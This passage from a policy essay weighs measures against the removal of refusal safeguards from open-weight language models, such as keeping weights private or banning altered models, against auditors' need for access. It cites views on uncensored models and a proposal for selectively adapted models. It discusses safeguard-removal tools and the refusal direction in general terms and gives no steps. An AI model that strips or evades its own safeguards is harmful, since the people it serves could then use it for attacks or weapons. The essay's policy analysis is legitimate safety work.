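Measures that more directly prevent people from removing safeguards tend to interfere more with audits, because both removal and auditing require a copy of the weights and the freedom to change what the model computes. Keeping weights private stops outsiders from removing safeguards, but it also means that only people the developer approves can audit the model. Restricting interpretability tools would be worse, because auditors need them more than attackers do. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data avoids this conflict because it doesn't restrict access to the model, but in computer security it would also make the model less useful to defenders.

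Limits on distributing altered models do less damage to audits, because auditors can do most of their work on models they alter privately. A ban on publishing altered models would mainly affect small groups that can't alter a very large model themselves, and researchers who study how altered models spread. A host could let them apply for access, but someone would then have to decide who counts as an auditor. Supporters of open weights value them partly because nobody has to make that decision.

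It is unclear how much such limits would hinder other users. The public radio station WNYC reports that police may use a model without refusals to simulate a terrorist attack, and that security researchers also have uses for one. The developer of one safeguard-removal tool claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a summary of Transformer's reporting. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Neither offers figures on who downloads these models.

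Andrew Arditi, who helped to discover the refusal direction, wants researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits. People could then adapt a model to their needs without removing all of its protections. A security tester might get a model that helps with authorised attacks but still refuses to help with weapons, and would have less reason to download one that answers everything. Hosts would have to distinguish such a model from one that somebody had altered just as selectively to commit a crime, and the two might behave identically.
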